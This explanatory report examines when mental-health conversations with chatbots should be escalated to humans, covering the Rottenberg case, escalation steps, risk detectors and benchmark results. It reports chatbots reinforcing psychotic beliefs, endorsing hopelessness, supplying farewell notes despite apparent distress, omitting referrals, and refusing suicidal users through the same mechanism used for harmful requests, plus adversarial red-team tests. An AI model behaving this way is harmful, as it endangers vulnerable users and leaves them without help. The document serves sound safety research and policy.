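# When a chatbot should bring in a trained human: psychiatric warning signs, and the comparison with nuclear command and military aviation

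## What escalation to a human means and who has proposed it

Many people now use chatbots to talk about their mental health, and some describe suicidal thoughts, delusions or mania that no relative or clinician knows about. Researchers, clinicians and bereaved relatives have proposed that the service should then bring in a trained person. This is usually called escalation, meaning any step by which a chatbot service brings a human into a case because of signs of psychiatric risk. Some sources use the term differently. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), for instance, grades chatbots on "under" and "over" escalation, but means only how forceful a safety message the program itself produces. The dispute over human involvement is about what happens beyond that message.

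### The Rottenberg case

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in February 2025. Five months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found a conversation of nearly 1,800 pages with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. Sophie had used it for recipes and cover letters, and also as a therapist persona named Harry. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the logs in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025). Around early November, Sophie had written that she was planning to end her life within weeks. She also wrote that she was seeing a therapist but not being truthful with her, and that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not intend to.

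In December Sophie told her parents that she was suicidal, so it is not quite accurate to say, as later accounts often do, that no human knew. But she presented the crisis as passing and herself as committed to living, and her parents had no way to know how much she was leaving out. Only the chat log contained her earlier plan and the fact that she was misleading her therapist.

ChatGPT urged Sophie to reach out to someone, recommended professional help and a safety plan, and gave her a crisis line number. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether she contacted the line, and Reiley thinks the long bulleted replies were easy to ignore. According to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final conversation happens with a machine*, Sophie had asked the program to keep everything private and not to refer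 her to anyone. In her essay, Reiley asks whether ChatGPT's makers should have programmed it to report the danger to someone who could have intervened. She does not claim that a report would have saved her daughter, and one case could not establish that.

### Chatbots, crisis lines and the signs at issue

Sophie was using a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which answers questions on any subject. Nobody markets or regulates these products as health care. Companion chatbots, such as Replika or Character.AI, offer a continuing relationship with an artificial character. Purpose-built mental health chatbots, such as Wysa, offer exercises or support designed for people in distress, usually with no clinician in the conversation. Most of the argument about escalation concerns general-purpose chatbots, because they have by far the most users.

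A crisis line is a telephone, text or chat service whose staff are trained in suicide prevention. In the United States, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline has run since 2022. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a common method in which crisis line staff ask callers directly about suicidal thoughts and plans, persuade them to accept help, and refer them to it. If staff judge the danger imminent, they sometimes call the police or an ambulance.

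Four kinds of psychiatric sign matter here:

- Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, and runs from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move in both directions along this range, sometimes within one conversation.
- Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, as when a person hears voices or holds a fixed false belief.
- Mania is a spell of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, typically with little sleep, racing thoughts and reckless decisions.
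- Severe self-neglect means that someone has stopped eating, washing or taking medicine they depend on.

The literature covers these warning signs unevenly. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) sorts crisis messages into six categories: thoughts of suicide, self-injury without a wish to die, panic or acute anxiety, urges to hurt other people, distress over alcohol or drugs, and dangerously reckless behaviour. It has no separate category for psychosis, mania or self-neglect. Most proposals for escalation focus on suicide, and it is unclear how well they apply to a user who is deluded and feels no need of help.

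### Six steps, from a phone number to a knock at the door

Escalation can mean very different things to the person on the receiving end. The table sets out six steps in rough order of intrusiveness.

| Step | Who acts | Who learns what | Does the user agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signposting | The chatbot shows a helpline or other resource | Nobody new, unless the user makes contact | Yes; the user decides whether to call |
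| Warm handoff | The chatbot connects the user to a human helper, then steps back | The helper learns what the user says, and perhaps a summary of the chat | Yes, at the time |
| Human review | A trained person reads a flagged conversation and decides whether to do more | The reviewer learns what the user wrote | Seldom at the time; at most through terms accepted earlier |
| Third-party notification | The company contacts a relative, a chosen contact or an authority | The recipient learns that the user may be at risk, with or without details | Sometimes in advance, sometimes never |
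| Human takeover | A person replaces the chatbot in the live conversation | That person sees the conversation and what follows | Not necessarily |
| Emergency dispatch | Police or an ambulance crew go to the user | Responders learn who and where the user is, and why someone raised the alarm | Usually not |

Marek, an invented user, is 34 and lives alone. For a week he has been writing to a general-purpose chatbot late into the night, in longer and longer messages. He has hardly slept. He believes a colleague is sending him messages through the radio, and tonight he writes that it would be easier not to wake up. Mania, psychosis and passive suicidal ideation are all possible.

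With signposting, the chatbot shows Marek a crisis line number and suggests that he see a doctor. He reads this and keeps typing. The chatbot alerts no one else, and a man who thinks the radio is addressing him may see no reason to call a suicide line.

In a warm handoff, the chatbot offers to connect Marek to a counsellor straight away. If he accepts, the counsellor joins with a short summary, so he does not have to start over. If he declines, the step ends there. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which adolescents with depression or anxiety did significantly better with warm handoffs than with electronic referrals, but human health workers made those handoffs. Participants in a workshop that Partnership on AI held in March 2026 regarded the chatbot version as a largely unsolved design problem.

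Users may also refuse escalation. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), participants ranked six possible replies to a suicidal disclosure. Acknowledgement followed by standard crisis resources ranked first overall, but participants were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The study also computed a score that is positive when a person prefers resources or handoff over further conversation with the chatbot. The score was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 among those with any, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. These results suggest that many of the people the offer is meant for will turn it down, although the score combines helpline numbers with live handoff and so cannot show that people at risk reject human contact itself.

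In human review, software flags Marek's conversation without waiting for his answer, and a reviewer, probably an employee or contractor of the company, reads some or all of it. The reviewer can consider the radio and the lost sleep together with the remark about not waking up, and may decide to do nothing more. Marek might never find out that a person read his messages. Some users would mind that more than a message sent openly to a relative, so the ranking of the steps is approximate.

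Suppose the reviewer is worried and tells Marek's sister that he may be struggling and that she should check on him. The reviewer can do this without showing her anything he wrote. If Marek named her as a contact beforehand, as users of OpenAI's optional Trusted Contact feature do, he has agreed to this in principle. If he named nobody, the company has to find a relative itself or go to an authority without his agreement.

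In a human takeover, a crisis worker replaces the chatbot within the same conversation and, ideally, tells Marek so. The main difference from a warm handoff is that Marek did not ask for it. A worker also has to be on duty when he is writing. A draft rule in China would make takeover compulsory in some cases.

The worker may conclude that Marek is in immediate danger and ask the emergency services to go to his flat. Crisis workers call this active rescue. It requires the company to know where he is, and it can lead to a stay in hospital against his will. People who have experienced such interventions told Saltz and Leibowicz that they are often fraught, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary hold.

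Companies have mostly kept to the options near the top of the table. Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed the public policies of the leading AI companies in February 2026 and found that nearly all provided crisis resources and some had human review teams. They knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support. Trusted Contact launched in May, after the survey.

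### The proposals

The most cautious proposals would point users to help without bringing a human into the conversation. Mindy Nunez Duffourc and two co-authors, in work described in Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility*, want chatbots to state that they are not approved medical tools, to stop impersonating therapists, and to guide users toward appropriate resources when they need a professional.

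The neuroscientist Ziv Ben-Zion takes a similar position. In a 2025 commentary in *Nature*, he called for chatbots to keep reminding users that they are not human, flag language that indicates psychological distress, observe limits on what they will discuss, and undergo audits involving clinicians and ethicists. A flag may lead to advice to seek help, but the clinicians in his proposal audit the chatbots and never meet the user. A system he helped build doesn't put users in contact with clinicians either. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a second AI model that checks exchanges with a companion chatbot and inserts a warning when it detects problems such as encouragement of over-attachment or isolation. In 498 test conversations, SHIELD cut the share with inappropriate content from 12.9% to 5.2%. It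 looks for unhealthy dynamics between user and chatbot, so it might not issue a warning when a user is in danger but the chatbot responds appropriately.

The program in Reiley's question would report danger to someone able to act, which is third-party notification. Her concrete proposal is more limited. The chatbot would give no further advice until the user had completed a safety plan. Clinicians use such plans to record warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, and a user could fill one in without anyone else seeing it. She also wants companies to work with suicide experts to connect users to the right help, which might include a warm handoff.

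Her essay also gives a reason to hesitate over reporting. A human therapist who had read what Sophie typed might have encouraged inpatient treatment or had her committed, and Reiley suspects that Sophie held back from her therapist because she feared this. Talking to a chatbot had fewer consequences. If chatbots were known to report, some users would presumably stop confiding in them too.

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, goes further. In the MPR News story, she said that a person with suicidal intent needs a human who can assess the risk and get them to care, and she suggested that someone trained to do this might "jump into the conversation" and ask whether they could help. This is close to human takeover, although asking first leaves the user some room to refuse.

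Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend a graduated protocol that ranges from helpline recommendations to "active expert-in-the-loop involvement". It should balance the user's autonomy against safety, and users should be told clearly when and how it applies. They also recommend lifting paywalls and usage limits when a crisis is detected, so that nobody in acute distress loses access for commercial reasons. Their outline does not specify which signs should move a case from one level to the next, or whether the expert reads, advises or takes over, and they warn against treating their recommendations as guidance for deployment.

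The phrase "in the loop" is also ambiguous. In its strict sense, a human in the loop is someone whose approval a system needs to complete a given action. A reviewer who reads Marek's conversation while the chatbot keeps answering him does not meet that definition, unless the company cannot message his sister until the reviewer approves.

Grando and Solomonides (2026), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, a briefing for a policy summit of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), ask for clear escalation pathways, continuous monitoring and openness about which parts of a service are human. Their example, unusually, concerns psychosis. Some patients stop treatment too early after leaving hospital and relapse. A chatbot could check in with them, software could track their communication, movement and activity for early signs of deterioration, and the response could rise from automated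 messages to outreach by health workers or emergency clinicians. This plan covers several of the six steps. It also has a large advantage over escalation from a general-purpose chatbot, because a care team already knows the patient and can discuss the arrangement before anything goes wrong. The briefing also describes how such a plan can fail, through an invented patient, Nico. Nobody tells him that the chatbot he leaves hospital with is unfit for crises. He comes to confide only in the chatbot, its monitoring produces no alert as he gets worse, and no clinician learns that he is deteriorating.

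Ethan Rhee, a student writer, argues both sides in Columbia Political Review's *You're Absolutely Right*. He supports sending conversations with signs of suicidal ideation to humans who decide whether to intervene, an idea he credits partly to Reiley, who had only raised it as a question. As precedents, he notes that doctors treat people who arrive unconscious after a suicide attempt, therapists and teachers have to report signs of danger, and social media companies employ people to judge flagged posts. He also sees a risk to privacy, because chatbot users, unlike people who post on social media, have not agreed to let other people read their messages, and sensitive records can leak. He cites a Brown University study in which chatbots repeatedly broke ethical standards for counselling despite human guidance. Even as he describes it, that study concerns how well chatbots counsel, so it offers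 little evidence on whether a trained reader of flagged conversations could help. Mandatory reporting is also an uneven precedent, because the rules differ between countries and between adults and children, as Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues point out. Rhee ends by accepting human review as one measure among several and putting his main hope in education about AI.

Choosing between these proposals depends first on whether software can recognise the signs, including ones as oblique as Marek's remarks about the radio. If it cannot, reviewers will read the private conversations of people who are well and miss some who are in danger. Someone must also supply the trained humans, and by OpenAI's own figures more than a million users a week show explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The choice also depends on how people respond to intervention. Wilcox expects a trained stranger to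 help, while Reiley's account of her daughter suggests that the prospect of intervention can make a person stay silent. Finally, someone must have a duty to act. Rhee borrows that duty from therapists and teachers, who know their patients and pupils, and it is far from clear that it applies to a company that knows its user only as an account.

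## Recognising warning signs in a conversation

Every form of escalation, except a helpline number shown to all users, starts with software detecting that something is wrong. The difficulty of detection depends on what the user writes, and a single overall score can combine results from four quite different tasks.

### Four detection tasks

The easiest warning sign to recognise is an explicit statement of intent, such as "I have decided to end my life." The software has to rule out a song lyric, a character in a story or an account of something long past, but otherwise the meaning is clear from the sentence alone. Sophie Rottenberg typed a statement of this kind in early November.

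Indirect hints are harder to recognise. Someone who writes "Can you help me write a farewell letter to my sister? I've already found someone to take the cat" may be considering suicide or may be emigrating. The software has to estimate how likely the risk of suicide is, and a setting that catches most people in danger will also flag some who are just moving abroad.

Some warning signs appear only as a gradual change across several messages. A user might mention bad sleep one week and say the next that he has left his choir. Later he might ask how long his colleagues would take to notice if he stopped coming in. To recognise the pattern, the software has to keep the earlier messages and assess how they change. It cannot do this if he opens a new conversation each time and the service does not connect them.

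The hardest warning signs to recognise are those of psychosis or mania in a user who thinks nothing is wrong. Such a user might write, "I've slept two hours a night all week and never felt better. Help me write to the bank, I'm putting my savings into my invention." A person drifting into despair usually writes about distress at some point, but this user reports feeling wonderful and wants help with a letter. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, point out that such people may come to a chatbot to discuss the content of their thoughts without mentioning their mental health. Recognising that content as a symptom typically requires knowing the person's history and circumstances, which a chatbot seldom does.

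The order is approximate, because a florid delusion set out in one message can be easier to spot than a guarded hint. One person may also present several tasks at once. Marek's remark about not waking up is a hint, his lengthening late-night messages are a drift, and his belief about the radio belongs to the fourth group.

### How a detector works

*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* describes a July 2026 system that the digital health company Sword Health built. The system follows a common design in that it sits outside the chatbot and works in three steps.

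1. A small, fast classifier reads each new message together with all the earlier turns of the conversation. It sorts the message as safe, as a risk of self-harm or as a risk of harm to others.
2. A slower model, which the developers call a pass-gate, reasons about the flagged messages only. Its job is to remove false alarms such as "this deadline is killing me", or a memory of a past crisis with no sign of present risk.
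3. If the pass-gate confirms the risk, the software adds a written protocol to the chatbot's instructions. The protocol draws on standard screening questions for suicide risk, on safety planning and on the 988 line. The chatbot then writes its reply with that guidance in front of it.

A service could also send the confirmed flag to a human reviewer after the second step, but Sword Health's researchers tested only the effect on the chatbot's replies.

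For realistic material, Sword Health's team built 200 patient profiles from the clinician-labelled crisis texts in *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025). A language model played each patient in conversation with one of two chatbots, GPT-5-chat or Qwen3.5-27B. Five psychologists then labelled 662 transcripts turn by turn. A conversation counted as risky if at least one psychologist saw a risk that called for action.

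*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier filter, developed at the health technology company Verily, that reads one message at a time. A language model with detailed clinical instructions first decides whether the message shows a crisis, then names the type, such as psychosis. The team tested this filter and two general-purpose safety filters on 1,800 simulated messages and 794 human-written ones from a public NVIDIA dataset. The table gives sensitivity (the share of real cases that a detector flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases that it does not flag).

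| Detector | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 1,800 simulated messages | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Verily filter | 794 NVIDIA messages | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI moderation model | 1,800 simulated messages | 0.419 | 0.999 |
| OpenAI moderation model | 794 NVIDIA messages | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 1,800 simulated messages | 0.759 | 0.756 |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 794 NVIDIA messages | 0.907 | 0.886 |
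| Sword Health system | Single posts from CRADLE Bench | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Sword Health system | 400 simulated conversations, each judged as a whole | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Sword Health system | The same conversations, judged turn by turn | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Verily's near-perfect results in the first row came from a fairly easy test. About 91% of the crisis messages were explicit, and the harmless ones were about things like appointments, insurance bills and test results, so the filter mostly had to separate open statements of danger from routine office matters. On the NVIDIA messages, it flagged about one in seven harmless messages.

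The rows for OpenAI's model show how much a score depends on the test. The model caught 42% of crises in one set and 88% in the other, partly because Verily's categories include some, such as neglect, that a general filter does not cover. Nelson and colleagues expect many false alarms wherever crises are rare, and want people to check their filter's alerts rather than rely on it alone.

Sword Health's turn-by-turn figure of 0.57 mostly reflects differences in timing. In 55% of the risky conversations, the system raised its first flag at the same turn as the psychologists, and in 35% it did so later. A delay of one turn may do little harm when a chatbot is choosing its next reply, but it matters more if the user is about to end the conversation.

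Neither detector has been shown to handle the two hardest tasks. Sword Health's system tracks drift within one conversation, but the researchers did not model risk across repeated conversations, and their categories do not cover mania or psychosis without a threat of harm. Verily's filter does check for psychosis, and it caught more than 90% of the messages in every crisis category. But each of those messages was written to show a crisis in a few words, and the man with the invention would not present himself that way.

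### Tests of the chatbots' own responses

Outside researchers seldom see a consumer chatbot's internal flags, so they infer from its replies whether it detected the danger.

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), a public test from the mental health company Spring Health, automates the assessment of how chatbots respond to possible risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe three stages: a language model plays a user in a conversation with the chatbot, a judging model assesses the transcript, and the judgements are converted into a rating for the chatbot. The judging model uses a scoring guide to check whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human care, kept a supportive tone and respected the limits of an AI.

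In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested the automated judge by comparing its scores with those of clinicians. They simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, using ten user profiles that ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk. Three clinicians from a group of six scored each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81.

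The chatbot did worst at asking about risk. In half the conversations, the judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. This matters for the second task because a direct question is the obvious way to resolve a hint. If a chatbot responds warmly to the farewell letter but asks nothing, neither it nor any later reviewer has much basis for judging whether the user is at risk.

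Weilnhammer and colleagues removed that difficulty by putting every relevant fact in the first message. Working mainly in March 2026, they gave 15 chatbots 112 invented psychiatric cases and asked how soon each person needed care: at a routine appointment, within a week, within 24 to 48 hours, or immediately. The chatbots included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4, along with older models such as GPT-4o.

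The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as one level less urgent than they were. Of their 786 wrong answers, 763 overstated the urgency. They were least accurate on cases that needed attention within a week, rating only about a fifth of them correctly. The pattern held when the researchers removed the triage instructions and simply asked for a recommendation.

In their explanations for the 23 misses, the chatbots often noted that a person was deteriorating badly or could no longer protect themselves, but chose a lower level because the person had no active suicidal intent and was not violent. A system that treats suicide as the standard example of an emergency will tend to underrate psychosis and severe self-neglect. The chatbots' stated confidence was high for all 23 misses, so it gave no warning of the errors.

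In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, tested a much larger range of conversations. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), it simulated more than 50,000 conversations in which users showed suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and scored dozens of models on 14 behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide openly or reinforce delusions. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* adds that the improvement was greatest where the crisis was clear and direct.

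Most models were still too ready to help with practical requests, such as writing farewell notes or fiction about suicide, when the user's distress should have been apparent. The newer ones often advised the user to seek support and then supplied the text. That is better than supplying it without comment, but it suggests that a system's expression of concern is poor evidence that it has understood the situation.

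Fifty clinicians designed role plays for the company Mpathic that tested six major models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that, across 300 conversations of 10 to 15 turns, the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly.

Evidence on psychosis and mania is thinner. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes SIM-VAIL, an automated test of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, including depression, psychosis and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and the chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with psychosis and mania. This fits the idea that users who are unaware of their illness are the hardest to recognise. But SIM-VAIL scored the risks in the replies,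 so its results don't show whether a chatbot failed to detect a delusion or detected it and affirmed it anyway.

### Recognising a crisis and referring the user

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October 2026, reported on new research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to direct users to help. The research was very probably *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published that month at the AI data company Scale AI.

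DistressBench contains 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. They also set criteria for a good reply to each conversation, nearly 7,000 in total. A panel of three AI models checked replies from 25 chatbots against these criteria. The best chatbot, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the criteria by weight, and the median chatbot met 71.4%.

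The chatbots were fairly good at recognising a crisis. The median chatbot met 82.5% of the criteria for identifying one, though Llama 4 Maverick met only 20.2%. Rein and colleagues found that in 12,824 of the 36,337 conversations (35.3%) where a chatbot met every identification criterion, it missed at least one criterion about resources, such as naming the right crisis service.

The chatbot's reply was incomplete in about a third of recognised crises, but it usually still offered some route to human help. Among 200 of these conversations examined more closely, it offered such a route in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route in the remaining 5.5%, or roughly 2% of all recognised conversations. In about a fifth of the longer cases, the chatbot had mentioned help earlier but not in its final reply, and only the final reply counted. Most of the shortfall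 was therefore advice that was too general or incomplete for the situation. For example, a phone number may not be enough for someone who cannot face a call.

In companion apps the gap is much wider. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the apps' public interfaces. The study simulated six users, from a teenager to an elderly widow, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. GPT-5.4 judged the transcripts. It counted a risk as recognised when the chatbot's reply matched the seriousness of the risk, and it also counted harmful behaviours, such as minimising the danger or endorsing hopeless beliefs.

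| System | Risk fully recognised, thoughts only | Risk fully recognised, explicit plan | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70.0% | 82.5% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% | 85.0–92.5% |

Replika, the other companion app, showed five or more harmful behaviours in 76.7% of its conversations. The crisis referral rate was 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots. Grok 4.3 is the clearest example of a chatbot that can recognise risk and still behave harmfully. It recognised the risk in 85% of conversations overall, but behaved about as harmfully as the companion apps.

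A separate study of simulated teenagers in crisis found a similar divide. HealthDay's *companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* reports that general chatbots recognised the need for a clinician or other professional in 90% of conversations, compared with 40% for companion chatbots, and referred the user to specific resources in 73.3%, compared with 11.1%. As Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* notes, the researchers did not compare the chatbots with human clinicians, so the percentages provide little evidence of how a professional would have done.

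Under the escalation proposal, a flag goes to a human reviewer, so its value does not depend on the chatbot writing a good reply. If software recognises most openly expressed crises but the chatbot's replies are inadequate, passing the case to a person could repair part of the failure. It would not help with the hints and delusions that the software never flags.

### Why recognition does not settle the reply

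In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason inside the models. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, more than 3,000 social media posts about suicide and self-harm. They presented each post in four ways: alone, with a label describing its suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol that clinicians helped write, and with both. Another model checked every reply for refusal and for 29 possible faults, including inattention, stigma and false information.

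Labelling a message as being about suicide, when done alone, made models more willing to engage but did not make their replies safer. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while the share of its replies with at least one fault rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Three other models also got significantly worse on these posts, and none got significantly better. On one set of posts, the label halved Gemma-3-27B's rate of inattention but raised its rate of inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant or unreliable sources of support.

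The protocol worked far better. Alone, it significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Together with the label, it did so in all 24, and faulty replies to the Reddit posts fell to between 1.9% and 3.3%. This supports the third step in Sword Health's design, where the protocol raised the estimated chance of a response that psychologists considered proper from 62.9% to 88.5% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% for Qwen3.5-27B.

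Goel and colleagues also examined activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They took the difference between the average activations for ordinary harmful requests and for harmless ones, which gave a direction that tracks refusal. The direction also predicted which suicidal disclosures a model would turn away, even though they had calculated it without any material on suicide. Some models seem to reject people in distress through the same mechanism they use to reject dangerous requests.

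The researchers then removed that component from two small models. Llama-3.1-8B almost stopped refusing, but the share of faulty replies to a selection of the Reddit posts rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, and the model named the suicide risk less often. When they restored the component in the other model, Phi-4-mini, with the protocol still in place, some refusals returned but few replies were faulty. The protocol had evidently changed more than the model's willingness to answer, so training a model to refuse less would not be enough to make it respond well. However, the causal experiments cover only these two models, and larger commercial systems may work differently.

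Some omissions may also reflect a different standard for what a good reply should include. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of their chatbots two replies, one of the chatbot's own that had failed a criterion and one that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. For 85% of the lost marks, the chatbot had not preferred the reply that met the criterion, though it could identify that reply when shown the criterion. When the missing item was a resource, the chatbots gave reasons for leaving it out in 39.4% of cases. A model's account of its preferences is weak evidence of why it wrote a reply. Still, clinicians might also disagree about whether every mention of despair calls for a crisis number, and Rein and colleagues leave that question open.

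### Where the results conflict

The studies largely agree that general-purpose chatbots now recognise most explicit statements, are worse at recognising subtle or gradual signs, and often respond poorly to the signs they do recognise. The findings conflict on several other points.

Chatbot rankings vary the most between studies. Liao and colleagues put Grok 4.3 among the most harmful systems and GPT-5.5 among the safest. Northeastern Global News describes a test in which Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet, while the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time. Different model versions and definitions of failure could explain much of the disagreement. A single ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing a chatbot for a vulnerable relative.

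Results also differ on whether chatbots do better as the danger becomes plainer. GPT-5.5 improved slightly when simulated users moved from thoughts to a plan, while Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.3 and the Character.AI characters got worse. In DistressBench, scores hardly changed with the stage of the crisis. Liao and colleagues' definition may explain part of the decline they found, because a reply has to be more serious to match a plan than to match a passing thought.

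A third conflict is that the chatbots in the triage study urged care too quickly, whereas those in DistressBench did too little. The triage study gave chatbots a complete case and, in most runs, required them to choose an urgency level, while DistressBench required them to notice danger during a conversation and act without being prompted. The same model could plausibly overreact to a full description of a moderate problem and underreact to an incomplete account of a serious one.

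Sword Health's detector was about as accurate in conversations of 11 to 18 turns as in shorter ones, but the chatbots in DistressBench scored 68.5% on conversations of several turns and 74.2% on single messages. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether length itself caused the difference. They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges in which testers deliberately tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail. Eighteen contained at least one violation, and in ten the model reinforced psychotic beliefs. Because the testers were trying to provoke failures, these results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them, but three-turn tests would be unlikely to reveal them.

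### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all these conversations involved simulated users, and the simulations are weakest in the cases where warning signs are hardest to detect. In the VERA-MH validation, clinicians rated the realism of the users' way of communicating at an average of 2.9 out of 5 and found the users repetitive. Bentley and colleagues had instructed some simulated users to be guarded and others to be open, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the instruction only 36.5% of the time. Because the test cannot reliably produce reticent users, it cannot measure well how chatbots handle them. The triage study had the opposite problem, with messages that typically ran to more than 500 words and left out nothing relevant, which is how few people in crisis write.

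Disagreement among clinicians sets another limit. Two clinicians reading the same triage case chose the same urgency level 63% of the time, and they agreed less on the middle levels, where the chatbots also did worst. In the VERA-MH study, when clinicians disagreed, most often one saw best practice and the other saw a high potential for harm. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label the safety of each turn, found agreement barely above chance, and withdrew that part of their analysis.

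The choice of whose judgement counts can therefore change a detector's score. Sword Health's researchers counted a conversation as risky if one psychologist thought so. When they required a majority, the share of the system's harm-to-others flags that were correct fell from 84% to 55%, though the results for self-harm barely changed. Ambiguous cases may have no agreed right answer to measure software against, and a human reviewer would face the same uncertainty.

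Language coverage is narrow. Verily's messages and DistressBench are entirely in English, and DistressBench assumes American crisis services. Liao and colleagues, however, use characters who reflect Singapore's mix of English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish. Six characters in one country cannot show how well detection works for a Polish or Nigerian user with different idioms of distress.

The systems also change faster than researchers can test them. Weilnhammer and colleagues could not repeat six failed trials because Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service they used. They and Sword Health's team tested the models through programming interfaces, which may lack the safeguards in the consumer apps. The Sword Health, Verily and Spring Health researchers were also evaluating their own companies' tools, so their findings deserve some caution.

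Most importantly, none of these studies followed real users to see what happened to them. Rein and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their scores track real-world harm, and the triage study measured neither patients' outcomes nor how people respond to the advice. A high score shows that a system handles scripted distress in ways that clinicians approve of, but not that its flags would pick out the people who later come to harm. That is much harder to test because such outcomes are rare.

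## False alarms, missed cases and the number of reviewers needed

Suicide and conversations about planning it are both rare, so most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it misclassifies very few people.

### How many people show the signs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people fall into both groups, so adding the two shares would count them twice.

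In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the rates from October 2025 still hold, about 1.8 million people a week (0.15%) show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 840,000 (0.07%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rates may have changed since then as new people joined and the chatbot changed. In its story on the Rottenberg case, NPR applied the same 0.15% rate to 900 million users and got 1.35 million.

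The 0.15% rate is uncertain too. OpenAI gives no margin of error, warns that its estimates may change materially, and notes that small differences in measurement matter a lot when the events are so rare. The figure also leaves out people who only hint at suicide, so a broader definition would raise it.

### From accuracy to flags

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a detector is the share of flagged cases that are real. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of all users who are real cases:

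PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the number of real cases the detector flags, and the denominator is that number plus the false alarms. At a prevalence of 0.15%, there are about 666 people without the signs for every person with them, so even a tiny error rate among those without the signs can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

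Suppose a detector assesses each of the 1.2 billion users once a week, with an assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99%.

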